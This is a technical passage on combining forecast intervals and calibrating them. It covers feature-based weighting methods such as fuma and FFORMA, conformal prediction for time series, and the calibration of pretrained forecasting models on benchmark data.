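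Dividing by the standard deviation keeps one method from taking nearly all the weight, but it discards the size of the differences between predicted scores. Three methods with predicted scores of 8, 16 and 32 would get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, and so would three methods with predicted scores of 8.00, 8.08 and 8.16, even though gaps of 1% are probably smaller than the error in the predictions.

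Fuma then drops any method whose weight is below a set fraction of the largest weight. Wang and colleagues chose this fraction, the threshold ratio, by trying a range of values on their 80,000 artificial series and keeping the one with the lowest average MSIS. At every frequency, the best value was 0.2 for a weighted average of the remaining intervals and 0.3 for an unweighted average. With a ratio of 0.2, Fuma keeps the methods whose predicted log MSIS is within 1.6 standard deviations of the best one.

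The table works through an example from the paper. The intervals in the last column are invented forecasts of door-handle sales.

| Method | Weight | Share of largest weight | Final weight | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 455–545 |
| ETS | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 450–560 |
| TBATS | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 460–550 |
| STL-AR | 0.01 | 0.03 | dropped | – |
| Random walk with drift | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 400–620 |
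| Theta | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 440–570 |
| Naive | 0.03 | 0.10 | dropped | – |
| Seasonal naive | 0.03 | 0.10 | dropped | – |

Five methods remain, and their weights add up to 0.93, so fuma divides each weight by 0.93. It then takes the weighted average of the five lower bounds and of the five upper bounds, which gives an interval from 450 to 558 boxes. Equal weights would give 441 to 569, because the wide random-walk interval would count as much as each of the others. The point forecast is the midpoint of the combined interval.

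### Averaging bounds or mixing distributions

The bounds of a 95% interval are quantiles, so fuma averages quantiles. The main alternative is to mix the forecast distributions. To draw from a mixture, a forecaster picks one method at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then draws a value from that method's distribution.

Suppose one method forecasts sales of 480 boxes and another forecasts 520, and the forecaster weights them equally. Both have normal errors with a standard deviation of 20. The right-hand columns give the coverage of the combined interval in two situations. In the first, sales actually vary around 500 with a standard deviation of 20. In the second, one of the two forecasts is exactly right, but nobody knows which.

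| Combination | 95% interval | Width | Coverage, sales centred on 500 | Coverage, one forecast right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the bounds | 461–539 | 78 | 95% | 83% |
| Mix the distributions | 447–553 | 106 | 99% | 95% |

When a forecaster averages the bounds, the width of the result is the weighted average of the original widths, however much the forecasts disagree. In a mixture, disagreement adds uncertainty. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) finds that averaging quantiles always gives the same mean as a mixture and a lower variance. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that averaging quantiles also keeps the shape of the distributions when they differ only in location and scale. In the example, the averaged forecast is still normal, while the mixture is flatter.

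The choice between mixing forecasts and averaging their quantiles depends on whether the original intervals have the right width. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that if every forecast expresses the right amount of uncertainty on average, their mixture expresses too much, and the excess grows with their disagreement. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) points out that if the forecasts are too narrow, averaging their quantiles can leave the result too narrow, and proposes a compromise between mixing and quantile averaging.

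Evidence from human experts supports this warning. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* reanalyses 49 studies of expert judgement. In 28 of them, a test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the averaged quantiles were statistically accurate. Only two or three rejections would be expected if they had all been accurate. Mixing does not guarantee good calibration either, because a mixture can still be too narrow if its component forecasts are overconfident and differ little, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022).

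### Fuma on the M4 series

Wang and colleagues tested fuma on M4's yearly, quarterly and monthly series. The totals below leave out the other frequencies, so they differ slightly from the official M4 scores. All results are for 95% intervals, and lower is better for both measures.

| Method | MSIS, yearly | MSIS, quarterly | MSIS, monthly | MSIS, total | ACD, yearly | ACD, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
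| Fuma, selected methods, weighted | 32.85 | 9.23 | 7.86 | 14.257 | 0.128 | 0.048 |
| Fuma, selected methods, equal weights | 32.86 | 9.28 | 7.90 | 14.291 | 0.124 | 0.048 |
| Fuma, all eight methods, weighted | 32.20 | 9.08 | 8.05 | 14.155 | 0.115 | 0.037 |
| ETS alone | 34.90 | 9.45 | 8.30 | 15.029 | 0.111 | 0.040 |
| All eight methods, equal weights | 38.05 | 9.48 | 9.01 | 16.159 | – | – |
| M4 runner-up | 27.48 | 9.38 | 8.66 | 13.397 | 0.014 | 0.016 |

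Selecting methods lowers the total MSIS from 16.159 for the plain average to 14.291, and weighting the selected methods lowers it by only another 0.034. But selection is not essential, because weighting all eight methods gives the lowest total of the three versions. Both steps reduce the influence of methods with poor predicted scores, so using both gains little over using one.

The version that does both still had the best average rank across the series, so it did slightly better on typical series. But keeping all eight methods probably made the worst misses less severe.

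Part of the improvement may be possible without features. STL-AR, the weakest method, had an MSIS of 127.7 on yearly series, and a forecaster could leave it out for every series. The median of four standard models that came sixth in M4 uses the same four models for every series, and its score on these three frequencies works out at about 15.3. That is better than the plain average of eight methods but worse than fuma. A fairer test would compare fuma with the best fixed subset of its own eight methods.

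The better scores did not come with better calibration. On yearly series, fuma's nominal 95% intervals covered 82.2% of outcomes (an ACD of 0.128), compared with 83.9% for ETS. Fuma's point forecasts were 12% more accurate than those of ETS on these series, which should have raised coverage at equal widths, so its intervals were probably narrower. With normal errors and unbiased forecasts, fuma's intervals would have to be about 46% wider to reach 95% coverage.

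Nothing in fuma corrects this, since it chooses weights by predicted MSIS without comparing coverage with the nominal level. It also averages the bounds, so the combined interval can't be wider than the widest interval it combines. Mixing the distributions would have widened the intervals wherever the methods disagreed, but Wang and colleagues tested only averages of the bounds.

The M4 runner-up beat fuma on total MSIS and total ACD without using features in its intervals. Its lead came from the yearly series, as fuma had the lower MSIS on quarterly and monthly data. Wang and colleagues describe the runner-up's intervals as an equal average of the naive, seasonal naive and Theta bounds, but *M4 methodology*, the entrants' own documentation, describes weights calculated from these methods' intervals on training data. On yearly series, Wang and colleagues report an MSIS of 56.6 for naive and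 44.5 for Theta, and the calculated weights may be why the combination did so much better there than its members.

Wang and colleagues advise caution when comparing fuma with the M4 entries, because they had access to the test data and the entrants did not. They trained the regressions on artificial series, but the M4 results could still have influenced their design choices.

### Learning weights directly

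Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020) describe in *FFORMA* (feature-based forecast model averaging) how the runner-up made its point forecasts. Fuma predicts each method's score and converts the scores into weights by a fixed formula, whereas FFORMA learns the weights directly.

The forecaster holds back the end of each training series, forecasts it with nine methods and records each method's loss. Gradient-boosted trees take the 42 features of a series and output a number for each method, which a softmax converts into weights. Training adjusts the trees to minimise

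Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢ(Fₙ) × Lₙᵢ

where Fₙ is the set of features of series n, wᵢ(Fₙ) is the weight of method i, and Lₙᵢ is that method's loss.

This formula averages the losses of the separate methods instead of measuring the loss of the combined forecast. If two methods forecast 480 and 520 boxes and actual sales are 500, both are off by 20. Any pair of weights gives an average loss of 20, although equal weights would give a perfect forecast. The average loss therefore doesn't fall when the methods' errors cancel. Minimizing it exactly would put all the weight on the method with the lowest expected loss, so the weights stay spread out only because the trees don't fit the training data perfectly.

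FFORMA's point-forecast loss was 14% lower than that of an equal average of its nine methods, according to *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022).

### Disagreement between forecasts as a feature

Features such as strength of seasonality are hard to estimate from a short history, and the patterns they describe may change. Kang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Forecast with Forecasts*, replaced them with measures of how much the methods' forecasts for a series disagree. The diversity of two methods is the average squared difference between their forecasts over the horizon. For a weighted combination,

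squared error of the combination = weighted average of the squared errors − Σ wᵢwⱼ × diversityᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of methods. If the forecasts are 480 and 520 and actual sales are 510, the squared errors are 900 and 100, which average 500. The diversity is 1,600, and multiplying it by the two weights of one half gives 400. The combined forecast of 500 has a squared error of 500 − 400, or 100.

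For intervals, Kang and colleagues calculated the diversity of lower bounds and of upper bounds for every pair of eight methods, which gave 56 numbers. They trained FFORMA's trees on these numbers with a loss that gave equal importance to point accuracy and MSIS. They also trained the trees on the usual 42 features with the same methods and loss, so only the features differed. These are the MSIS results for 95% intervals.

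| Weights based on | M4, all series | M4, yearly | M4, monthly | Consumer goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal weights) | 17.51 | 42.08 | 8.30 | 8.51 |
| 42 features | 14.59 | 32.02 | 7.82 | 8.13 |
| Diversity | 14.02 | 30.33 | 7.64 | 8.01 |
| Both | 14.03 | 30.40 | 7.62 | 7.92 |

The diversity version scores 13.4 on M4's yearly, quarterly and monthly series combined, the same as the runner-up and better than fuma's 14.3. Kang and colleagues learned the weights from M4 series rather than artificial ones, which may explain some of the difference from fuma. They also had access to the test data, and they say their results are not directly comparable with the contestants'.

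The last column comes from a more realistic test, which used 51 months of sales from a North American food manufacturer for 955 combinations of product and location. Kang and colleagues fitted the eight methods to the first 27 months, learned the weights from the next 12 and tested on the last 12. Weights based on diversity lowered MSIS by 6% compared with equal weights, far less than the 20% on M4. Weights based on the 42 features also improved the intervals, but their point forecasts were slightly worse than those from equal weights. A company with a few hundred products can probably expect gains closer to these than to those on M4.

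Kang and colleagues do not report the ACD, but they plot the share of outcomes below the upper bound against the bound's average height, which approximates the trade-off between stock and lost sales. For a given height, the diversity version generally covered more outcomes than any single method or the equal average, except on yearly data, where Theta had low upper bounds but could not reach high coverage.

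Diversity can also help decide which methods to drop. Fuma's threshold could keep two methods that make nearly the same forecast and drop a weaker one whose errors would offset theirs. Li and colleagues describe an algorithm that first removes methods with unusually variable errors. It then removes one method at a time to minimise the average squared error minus a multiple of the diversity, stopping when there is no meaningful improvement or only two methods remain. They report good results for both point forecasts and intervals.

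### Weights that change over time

The methods described so far give a series one set of weights for the whole forecast. *Bayesian forecast combination using time-varying features* (Li, Kang and Li, 2021) lets the weights change as the series does. The method recalculates the features as new data arrive. For each model, it multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, then uses a softmax to convert the models' totals into weights. If all the feature coefficients are zero, the weights are constant.

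The method uses these weights to mix whole forecast distributions, so disagreement between models widens the combined forecast. The coefficients are chosen to maximise the logarithmic score on past data, with a penalty on extreme values. One version also tries many subsets of features for each model and averages the resulting weights.

Their first test used daily returns of the S&P 500 share index and three models of changing variance, including GARCH. Over 1,193 one-day forecasts, the average logarithmic score (higher is better) was −1.303 with equal weights, −1.302 with the best constant weights and −1.270 with the version that selects features. That version typically gave the actual return a probability density about 3% higher than equal weights did. In the period they illustrate, the weight on GARCH peaked when a feature measuring volatility clustering did, as one would hope.

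Li and colleagues chose to calculate 15 features over a 100-day window after comparing results on the same 1,193 days used in this test, so the test was not entirely out of sample.

The second test combined ETS, naive, random walk with drift and ARIMA forecasts 18 months ahead for 1,428 monthly series from the M3 competition, M4's predecessor. The average log score rose from −3.40 with equal weights to −3.12 with feature-based weights, meaning the forecast density at the observed values was about 32% higher. Constant optimised weights scored −3.48, worse than equal weights, probably because short series contain too little information to estimate them.

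ARIMA had the most accurate point forecasts of the four methods but the worst logarithmic score, −5.13. This score heavily penalises a forecast when the outcome falls far out in its tails, so ARIMA's distributions were probably too narrow. The best combination still included ARIMA, along with ETS and the random walk with drift, perhaps because ARIMA provided an accurate centre and the other methods provided wider tails. Li and colleagues did not measure coverage or width, so the size of any improvement in calibration is unknown.

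### Separate weights for each quantile

Intermittent series need different features, because a decomposition into trend and season means little when most values are zero. In *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2022) chose nine features, including the average gap between sales, the variability of the amounts sold, the share of zeros and the number of consecutive zeros at the end of the series. They also tested a version based on the diversity of their 12 forecasting methods.

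Six of the 12 methods cannot produce quantiles directly. For each of these, the researchers added the corresponding quantile of the method's past errors to its point forecast. They then trained FFORMA's trees separately at four upper quantiles, using the scaled pinball loss. A method can therefore have a high weight for the 75% quantile and a low one for the 99.5% quantile.

The table shows the scaled pinball loss on M5's product-store series.

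| Weights based on | 75% | 83.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal weights) | 0.569 | 0.500 | 0.168 | 0.057 |
| 42 general features | 0.523 | 0.471 | 0.156 | 0.051 |
| Nine intermittent features | 0.516 | 0.456 | 0.150 | 0.046 |
| Diversity | 0.511 | 0.453 | 0.146 | 0.045 |
| M5 winner | 0.509 | 0.455 | 0.151 | 0.048 |

Weighting by diversity lowers the loss by 10% at the 75% quantile and 21% at the 99.5% quantile, compared with equal weights. It also beats the M5 winner at three of the four quantiles, though the winner had to forecast all twelve levels of the hierarchy and could not see the test data.

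On 5,000 monthly series of spare parts from Britain's Royal Air Force, the gain over equal weights at the 75% quantile was larger. Weighting by the nine features gave a loss of 0.402, compared with 0.629 for equal weights. But Croston's method, which forecasts the size of sales and the gaps between them separately, did almost as well on its own, with a loss of 0.404. At the 99.5% quantile, the loss was 0.182 for the nine features, 0.183 for the naive method and 0.192 for Croston's method.

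The spare parts results are also evidence against dropping weak methods too readily. Removing the worst performers before learning the weights raised the error of the point forecasts from 0.562 to 0.600. Even the naive methods were useful for highly intermittent series. The most important feature on both data sets was the run of zeros at the end of a series, which can indicate that a product has stopped selling.

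Using separate weights for each quantile can make the quantiles cross. Suppose one method forecasts 2 units for the 83.5% quantile and 3 for the 97.5% quantile, and another forecasts 5 and 8. If nearly all the weight is on the second method at 83.5% and on the first at 97.5%, the combined 83.5% quantile is about 5 units and the 97.5% quantile only about 3. A lower pinball loss also may not mean lower inventory costs, so *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* (2023) includes combinations based directly on those costs.

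*Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026), a study of prices in Great Britain, also sets weights by quantile, but it estimates them each week from recent forecasts instead of features. A method based on decision trees typically got more weight in both tails, and a neural network got more in the middle. Adding a third model improved the score for the whole distribution, mostly through the middle quantiles, but did not change coverage during price spikes.

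## Conformal prediction: correcting intervals from past errors

Weighting methods by features improved interval scores on M4, but fuma's nominal 95% intervals still covered only 82% of outcomes on yearly series. Conformal prediction corrects coverage more directly, by measuring an existing forecasting method's errors on data not used to fit it and setting the interval from the size of those errors. If this worked equally well for every series, coverage would no longer depend on features.

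### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, resembles the empirical intervals that Williams and Goodman built in 1971, but it adds an exact rule for choosing the quantile and a proof of coverage. For the door-handle planner, the steps are:

1. Fit the forecasting method to the early part of the sales history.
2. Forecast each of the remaining months, say 39 of them, and record the absolute errors.
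3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. For nominal coverage 1 − α and n errors, take the error with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here 0.95 × 40 is 38, so the planner takes the 38th smallest.
5. Extend the interval by that amount on each side of the new forecast.

If the three largest errors are 44, 47 and 63 boxes, the 38th smallest is 47, so a forecast of 500 boxes gives an interval from 453 to 547.

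The proof requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 39 past errors and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 40 ranks. It lies inside the interval if its rank is 38 or lower, which happens with probability 38/40, or 95%. This result holds for any distribution of exchangeable errors and for poor models, although a poor model will have wide intervals.

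Short histories limit the method. With 19 errors, a 95% interval has to use the largest one, and with fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of errors, so the interval is infinite. The 95% coverage is an average over all the sets of past errors the planner might have collected. If errors are independent, about one in eleven planners with 39 errors would get an interval with true coverage below 90%. With 199 errors, fewer than one in a hundred would.

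The guarantee also holds only on average across types of series. If a company pooled the errors of its calm and volatile series from the earlier example, split conformal prediction would again produce a single width, too wide for the calm series and too narrow for the volatile ones.

### Where exchangeability fails

Errors in time series are rarely exchangeable. If their standard deviation rises steadily from 10 to 20 boxes as sales grow, a 95% interval calibrated over the whole period extends about 30 boxes on each side of the forecast and covers only 87% of outcomes at the end of the period. If a break suddenly doubles the standard deviation, coverage drops from 95% to 67% until enough new errors have replaced the old ones. Errors also grow with the horizon, so pooling them across all horizons makes intervals too wide one month ahead and too narrow a year ahead.

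Dependence between errors does less harm if it fades quickly. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, prove a limit on the loss of coverage for stationary series. For a forecasting rule that is fixed in advance and uses no past values, the loss is at most

τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ)

for whichever gap τ gives the smallest total. Here β(τ) measures how much dependence remains between stretches of the series that are τ steps apart. If errors more than two months apart are independent, β(2) is zero, so the loss is at most 5 percentage points with 39 errors and 1 point with 199. Barber and Pananjady also construct series that lose almost a quarter of the maximum, so no proof could improve the limit very much.

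Coverage can fall far below the nominal level when dependence lasts longer. In *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022) simulated errors from a first-order autoregression with φ = 0.99. Nominal 90% intervals based on the latest 500 errors covered only 72.6% of the next 500 outcomes, and the misses came in long runs.

The relevant autocorrelation here is that of the errors, which can differ greatly from that of the series. A random walk has a first autocorrelation close to 1, but the naive method's one-step errors on it are independent. A forecaster should therefore calculate autocorrelation from past forecast errors as well as from the data.

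Splitting the data also leaves less of it for fitting the model. The jackknife avoids this by leaving out one observation at a time, fitting the model to the others and recording the error on the one left out. *Leave a Window Out* (Jiang, Barber and colleagues, 2026) shows that the jackknife can fail badly even with mild dependence. The observation just after the omitted one shares some of its random variation, so the model predicts the omitted value better than it could predict a real future value.

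In simulations with 200 observations, the jackknife's coverage fell well below 90% when each observation consisted of many variables, while split conformal prediction stayed close to 90%. Modifying the jackknife to also leave out a short window after each observation restored its coverage and gave smaller prediction regions than split conformal prediction.

### Adjusting the level after each outcome

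Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, changes the level of the interval after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

The target miss rate α is fixed, αₜ is the level the forecaster uses at time t, and missₜ is 1 if the outcome falls outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how quickly the level changes.

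With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.00475 and a hit raises it by 0.00025, so 19 hits cancel one miss. With the planner's 39 errors, one miss moves the bound from the second-largest error, 47 boxes, to the largest, 63. After six misses in a row, the required rank exceeds 39 and the interval becomes infinite.

Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of misses approaches α in the long run for any series whatsoever, including one with trends and breaks. After T forecasts, the difference between the two is at most

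(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

In this example the limit is 191/T. Guaranteeing coverage within one percentage point of the target therefore takes 19,100 forecasts, or 52 years of daily data. A step size of 0.05 reduces this to 2,000 forecasts but makes the intervals much less stable. Actual coverage usually gets close to the target far sooner, but the guarantee has no practical value for a planner with ten years of monthly forecasts.

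The guarantee also applies only to average coverage over time. Huang and Qiu (2025), in *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model*, point out that a method could achieve 90% coverage by giving infinite intervals 90% of the time and empty ones the rest. A less extreme method could miss too often in every recession and still average 90% by covering more than 90% of outcomes in calm years.

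In practice, updating often also helps within such periods. Gibbs and Candès forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks and measured the coverage of 90% intervals over moving two-year windows. For the four stocks they present, coverage with a fixed level moved far from 90%, and the intervals failed to cover Fannie Mae's volatility during the 2008 financial crisis. With updating, coverage varied no more than it would if misses were independent. They chose these four stocks because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but updating performed well on all 12.

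The best step size depends on how autocorrelated the errors are. Zaffran and colleagues show that when errors are exchangeable, updating does nothing but widen the intervals. For normal errors and 99% intervals, a step size of 0.05 adds 3.4% to the average width. As autocorrelation increases, the best step size rises because recent misses become informative. It falls when autocorrelation is very strong because large steps then make the intervals unstable. In the φ = 0.99 example, a step size of 0.01 raised coverage from 72.6% to 90%, and a step size of 0.05 raised it to 92%.

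To avoid choosing one step size, Zaffran and colleagues run several versions with different ones and give more weight to those with a lower past pinball loss. They call this method AgACI. *AdaptiveConformal* (2023), which describes an R package for such methods, notes that it is unclear how to derive a coverage guarantee for AgACI.

### Control-based updating and several horizons

Conformal PID control adjusts the distance from the forecast to the bound directly, using an idea from engineering (proportional–integral–derivative control). The distance is the sum of three parts:

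- a running threshold, which rises after a miss and falls slightly after a hit
- a correction for the total number of misses so far, which becomes very steep if that total drifts far from the target
- a forecast of the next error.

When forecasts cover several horizons, feedback arrives late, because a planner must wait twelve months to learn whether a twelve-month forecast missed. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (Wang and Hyndman, 2024) adapts PID control to this delay by keeping a separate threshold for each horizon.

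Wang and Hyndman's method, AcMCP, also uses the correlation of errors across horizons. A surprise next month carries over into the errors at longer horizons. When forecasts are optimal, an h-step error shares up to h − 1 months of surprises with the h-step errors of forecasts made in nearby months. AcMCP predicts the next h-step error by averaging the predictions of a moving-average model of past errors at that horizon and a regression on the errors at shorter horizons from the same forecast date. It then shifts both bounds of the interval by the predicted error.

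Given the data so far, the expected error of an optimal point forecast is always zero, so the shift can only help if the forecasts are not optimal and leave some predictable error. The experiments fit this reasoning. On a simulated autoregression, for which Wang and Hyndman fitted the right type of model, the bounds with and without the shift mostly overlapped. On daily electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, the shift made the intervals narrower with similar coverage, especially at longer horizons.

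The simulated series also shows the drawback of adapting when nothing changes. The ideal widths below are calculated from the known process. Both methods' intervals covered about 90% of outcomes, as intended.

| Steps ahead | Ideal width | AcMCP | Adaptive conformal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.29 | 3.55 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 4.21 | 4.68 | 5.17 |
| 3 | 4.24 | 4.86 | 5.32 |

On average, AcMCP's intervals were 8% to 15% too wide, and those of adaptive conformal inference were 16% to 25% too wide. Wang and Hyndman had given adaptive conformal inference a step size much larger than the usual 0.005 to match AcMCP's steadiness.

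Monthly spending on eating out in Victoria is a harder case, with a trend, a seasonal pattern, and variation that grows with the level. Twelve months ahead, AcMCP's intervals covered 91.6% of outcomes with a median width of 297 million dollars, while those from adaptive conformal inference covered 85.5% with a median width of 182 million. The difference in coverage is only eight or nine outcomes, which is weak evidence that the much wider intervals are justified.

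AcMCP's long-run guarantee applies to each horizon separately. It does not cover all horizons jointly, individual forecast dates or short periods.

### Similar coverage, different scores

Wang and Girolimetto (2026) present *conformalForecast*, an R package that applies five conformal methods to the same point forecasts. They tested it on official forecasts of electricity prices in New South Wales for April 2026, using the most recent 192 errors, which cover two days. The table gives results for 90% intervals in Australian dollars per megawatt-hour; lower scores are better.

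| Method | Coverage | Mean width | Interval score, 15 minutes ahead | Interval score, 60 minutes ahead | Interval score, all horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 90.5% | 53.0 | 58.1 | 118.2 | 89.1 |
| Split, recent errors weighted more | 90.5% | 59.4 | 57.8 | 132.4 | 96.6 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 89.9% | 55.9 | 58.0 | 128.9 | 94.7 |
| PID control | 89.0% | 52.8 | 44.8 | 147.3 | 94.5 |
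| AcMCP | 88.9% | 47.2 | 56.4 | 121.4 | 90.2 |

Split conformal prediction had the best overall score, although prices that swing between calm and turbulent periods violate its main assumption. The short moving history probably already provided much of the adaptation that the other methods add. PID control predicted each error by repeating the last one, which worked well 15 minutes ahead and badly an hour ahead.

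Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, combine 343 PID controllers with different settings. Their method, PID-Expert, gives more weight to controllers with narrow intervals and few misses, and penalises misses more heavily when the combined interval has missed too often. They compared it with other methods on simulated series of 6,000 observations, which varied around a mean that stayed constant, drifted, or jumped. The point forecast was always zero. The last column gives the lowest coverage over any 500 consecutive outcomes, averaged over 100 simulations.

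| Mean of the series | Method | Coverage | Mean width | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | AgACI | 90.0% | 3.30 | 87.5% |
| Constant | PID control | 90.0% | 3.41 | 89.2% |
| Constant | PID-Expert | 90.0% | 3.34 | 88.6% |
| Drifting | AgACI | 90.3% | 5.69 | 87.0% |
| Drifting | PID control | 89.9% | 5.08 | 88.8% |
| Drifting | PID-Expert | 89.7% | 4.98 | 87.3% |
| Jumping | AgACI | 90.1% | 4.44 | 84.8% |
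| Jumping | PID control | 90.0% | 4.26 | 88.8% |
| Jumping | PID-Expert | 89.9% | 4.17 | 87.3% |

Overall coverage hardly differed between the three types of series, but every method's coverage dropped just after a jump. On the constant series, PID control's coverage was steadier than that of perfect intervals, whose lowest coverage would typically be below 88% by chance. PID control does this by widening intervals after a run of chance misses, even though the next outcome is no more uncertain. Very steady coverage therefore doesn't prove that each interval has the right width.

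Liu and colleagues also forecast hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, DC. Coverage was between 88.6% and 91.2% for every combination of forecasting model and conformal method. Changing the conformal method changed a given model's MSIS by at most about 5%. But with PID-Expert, switching from a random walk with drift to a neural network cut the MSIS from 6.03 to 2.84. Recalibration made average coverage similar across models, but interval width still depended on how well the model captured patterns such as the daily cycle.

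### Intervals that depend on the state of the series

A forecaster can use descriptive features to group series, then calibrate each group separately. In the calm and volatile example, this would restore 95% coverage in both groups. The split conformal guarantee holds within each group if the errors are exchangeable there and the forecaster defines the groups in advance. But each group needs at least 19 errors for a finite 95% interval. Splitting series into high and low on each of ten features creates 1,024 groups, which together would need at least 19,456 errors.

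Another option is to scale the errors. In their stock example, Gibbs and Candès divided each error by the volatility that a GARCH model had predicted for that day. Multiplying the quantile of these scaled errors by today's predicted volatility widens the interval in turbulent periods, before any misses occur.

Several recent methods use a neural network to learn the state of the series. In these methods, "feature" means the network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes just before its final forecast. These numbers summarise the recent past, but individually they have no fixed meaning, unlike features such as strength of trend.

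Huang and Qiu train a second model to predict a quantile of the forecast error from this representation. They then widen the interval after each miss and narrow it after each hit, as in adaptive conformal inference. They prove that if the second model predicts the error quantiles well and the step size is suitable, the typical coverage error at individual times is small. On 12 datasets, they report that their intervals achieve the desired coverage and are narrower than those of earlier methods. A forecaster could also give the second model descriptive features, which would make it easier to see why an interval is wide.

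*Attention-Based Feature Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the representation to find past periods that resemble the present, and gives more weight to errors from those periods. The method also measures errors within the representation instead of in the units of the forecast. It keeps the long-run guarantee of adaptive conformal inference, and in the best reported result its intervals were 88% smaller than those of the standard version.

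### The limit on conditional coverage

Without further assumptions, any method that guarantees 95% coverage at every exact value of a continuous feature must produce intervals of infinite expected width, even for independent data. Wang and Hyndman cite proofs of this by Lei and Wasserman (2014) and by Barber and colleagues (2021).

A forecaster almost never has two series with exactly the same strength of seasonality, such as 0.6137, and past errors at other values do not rule out much larger errors at 0.6137. To get a finite interval, the forecaster has to either assume that series with similar seasonality have similar errors or accept a guarantee that holds on average over a range of values, such as 0.5 to 0.7.

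## Intervals from pretrained forecasting models on benchmark data

A pretrained forecasting model can produce a probabilistic forecast for a new series from its recent values, using patterns learned from many other series. It can work without the longer history that classical methods need to fit a model, and without the past errors, from the same series or similar ones, that conformal methods need.

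### Four kinds of output

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* sorts these models by what they output for each future step.

| Output | Examples | Intervals available |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of a distribution | Lag-Llama, Moirai 1.1 | Any level, but the distribution family limits the shape |
| Probabilities for small ranges of values | Chronos-T5, TabPFN-TS | Any level, as finely as the ranges allow |
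| Quantiles | Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM | Only the levels used in training, unless software fills in others |
| Simulated future paths | Sundial, TimeDiT | Any level, but extreme quantiles need many paths |

Most recent models output quantiles, and users can get a narrower interval than they requested if the quantile levels don't extend far enough. The model t0-alpha, presented in *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), outputs five quantiles from 10% to 90%. If a user requests a more extreme quantile, its software returns the nearest of these, so a planner who asks for a 95% interval gets the 80% interval. TiRex's software also returns the nearest available quantile. On the GIFT-Eval benchmark, t0-alpha's 80% interval covered 78.4% of outcomes. When Meyer and colleagues extended the model's tails with an exponential curve, its 90% intervals covered 89.4%. Chronos-2 avoids the problem by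 training on 21 levels from 1% to 99%.

As with sales across stores in M5, a planner cannot get an interval for the year's total by adding up separate monthly quantiles. The planner can instead add up the months within each simulated path and take quantiles of the totals. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate such paths from a model's separate monthly forecasts.

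### Five models against two baselines

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five pretrained models that output quantiles: Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong. The baselines were ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each dataset. The main experiments forecast 64 steps ahead.

Their calibration error is the average distance, over the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, between a quantile's nominal level and the share of outcomes that fall below that quantile. A second measure averages empirical minus nominal coverage over the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals, so a negative value means under-coverage. All figures below are in percentage points, and the ranges span the five pretrained models.

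| Data | Calibration error, pretrained | N-BEATS | ARIMA | Coverage gap, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 1.2–1.5 | 6.1 | 17.6 | −0.7 to +2.4 |
| Crime reports, daily | 1.4–3.5 | 10.3 | 16.8 | −1.5 to +4.1 |
| Blood glucose, every 5 minutes | 3.1–5.0 | 9.2 | 14.1 | −3.4 to +5.0 |
| M5 department sales, daily | 3.1–5.2 | 10.8 | 13.1 | −5.1 to +2.6 |
| Heart rate, every second | 4.8–7.7 | 12.1 | 20.4 | −10.5 to +6.1 |
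| Patents, monthly | 15.4–25.9 | 24.2 | 24.7 | −20.1 to −2.8 |

Except on patents, every pretrained model was better calibrated than both baselines, and the models did not consistently under-cover or over-cover.

The comparison with ARIMA deserves little weight, however. Its intervals covered far too many outcomes on most of the datasets, whereas in other studies they have usually covered too few. In a control experiment on pure noise, where ARIMA should be almost perfect, its intervals were about twice the correct width. Its average coverage was 24 points too high, and doubling the width of perfect intervals would raise coverage by 25 points. The extra width looks more like an error in how the researchers calculated ARIMA's quantiles than a property of ARIMA. N-BEATS is a fairer comparison, but it had only about 700 observations per series to learn from.

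Adler and colleagues also retrained the final layer of each model to output different distributions. Quantiles, Student's t distributions and mixtures were about equally well calibrated, while normal distributions consistently over-covered.

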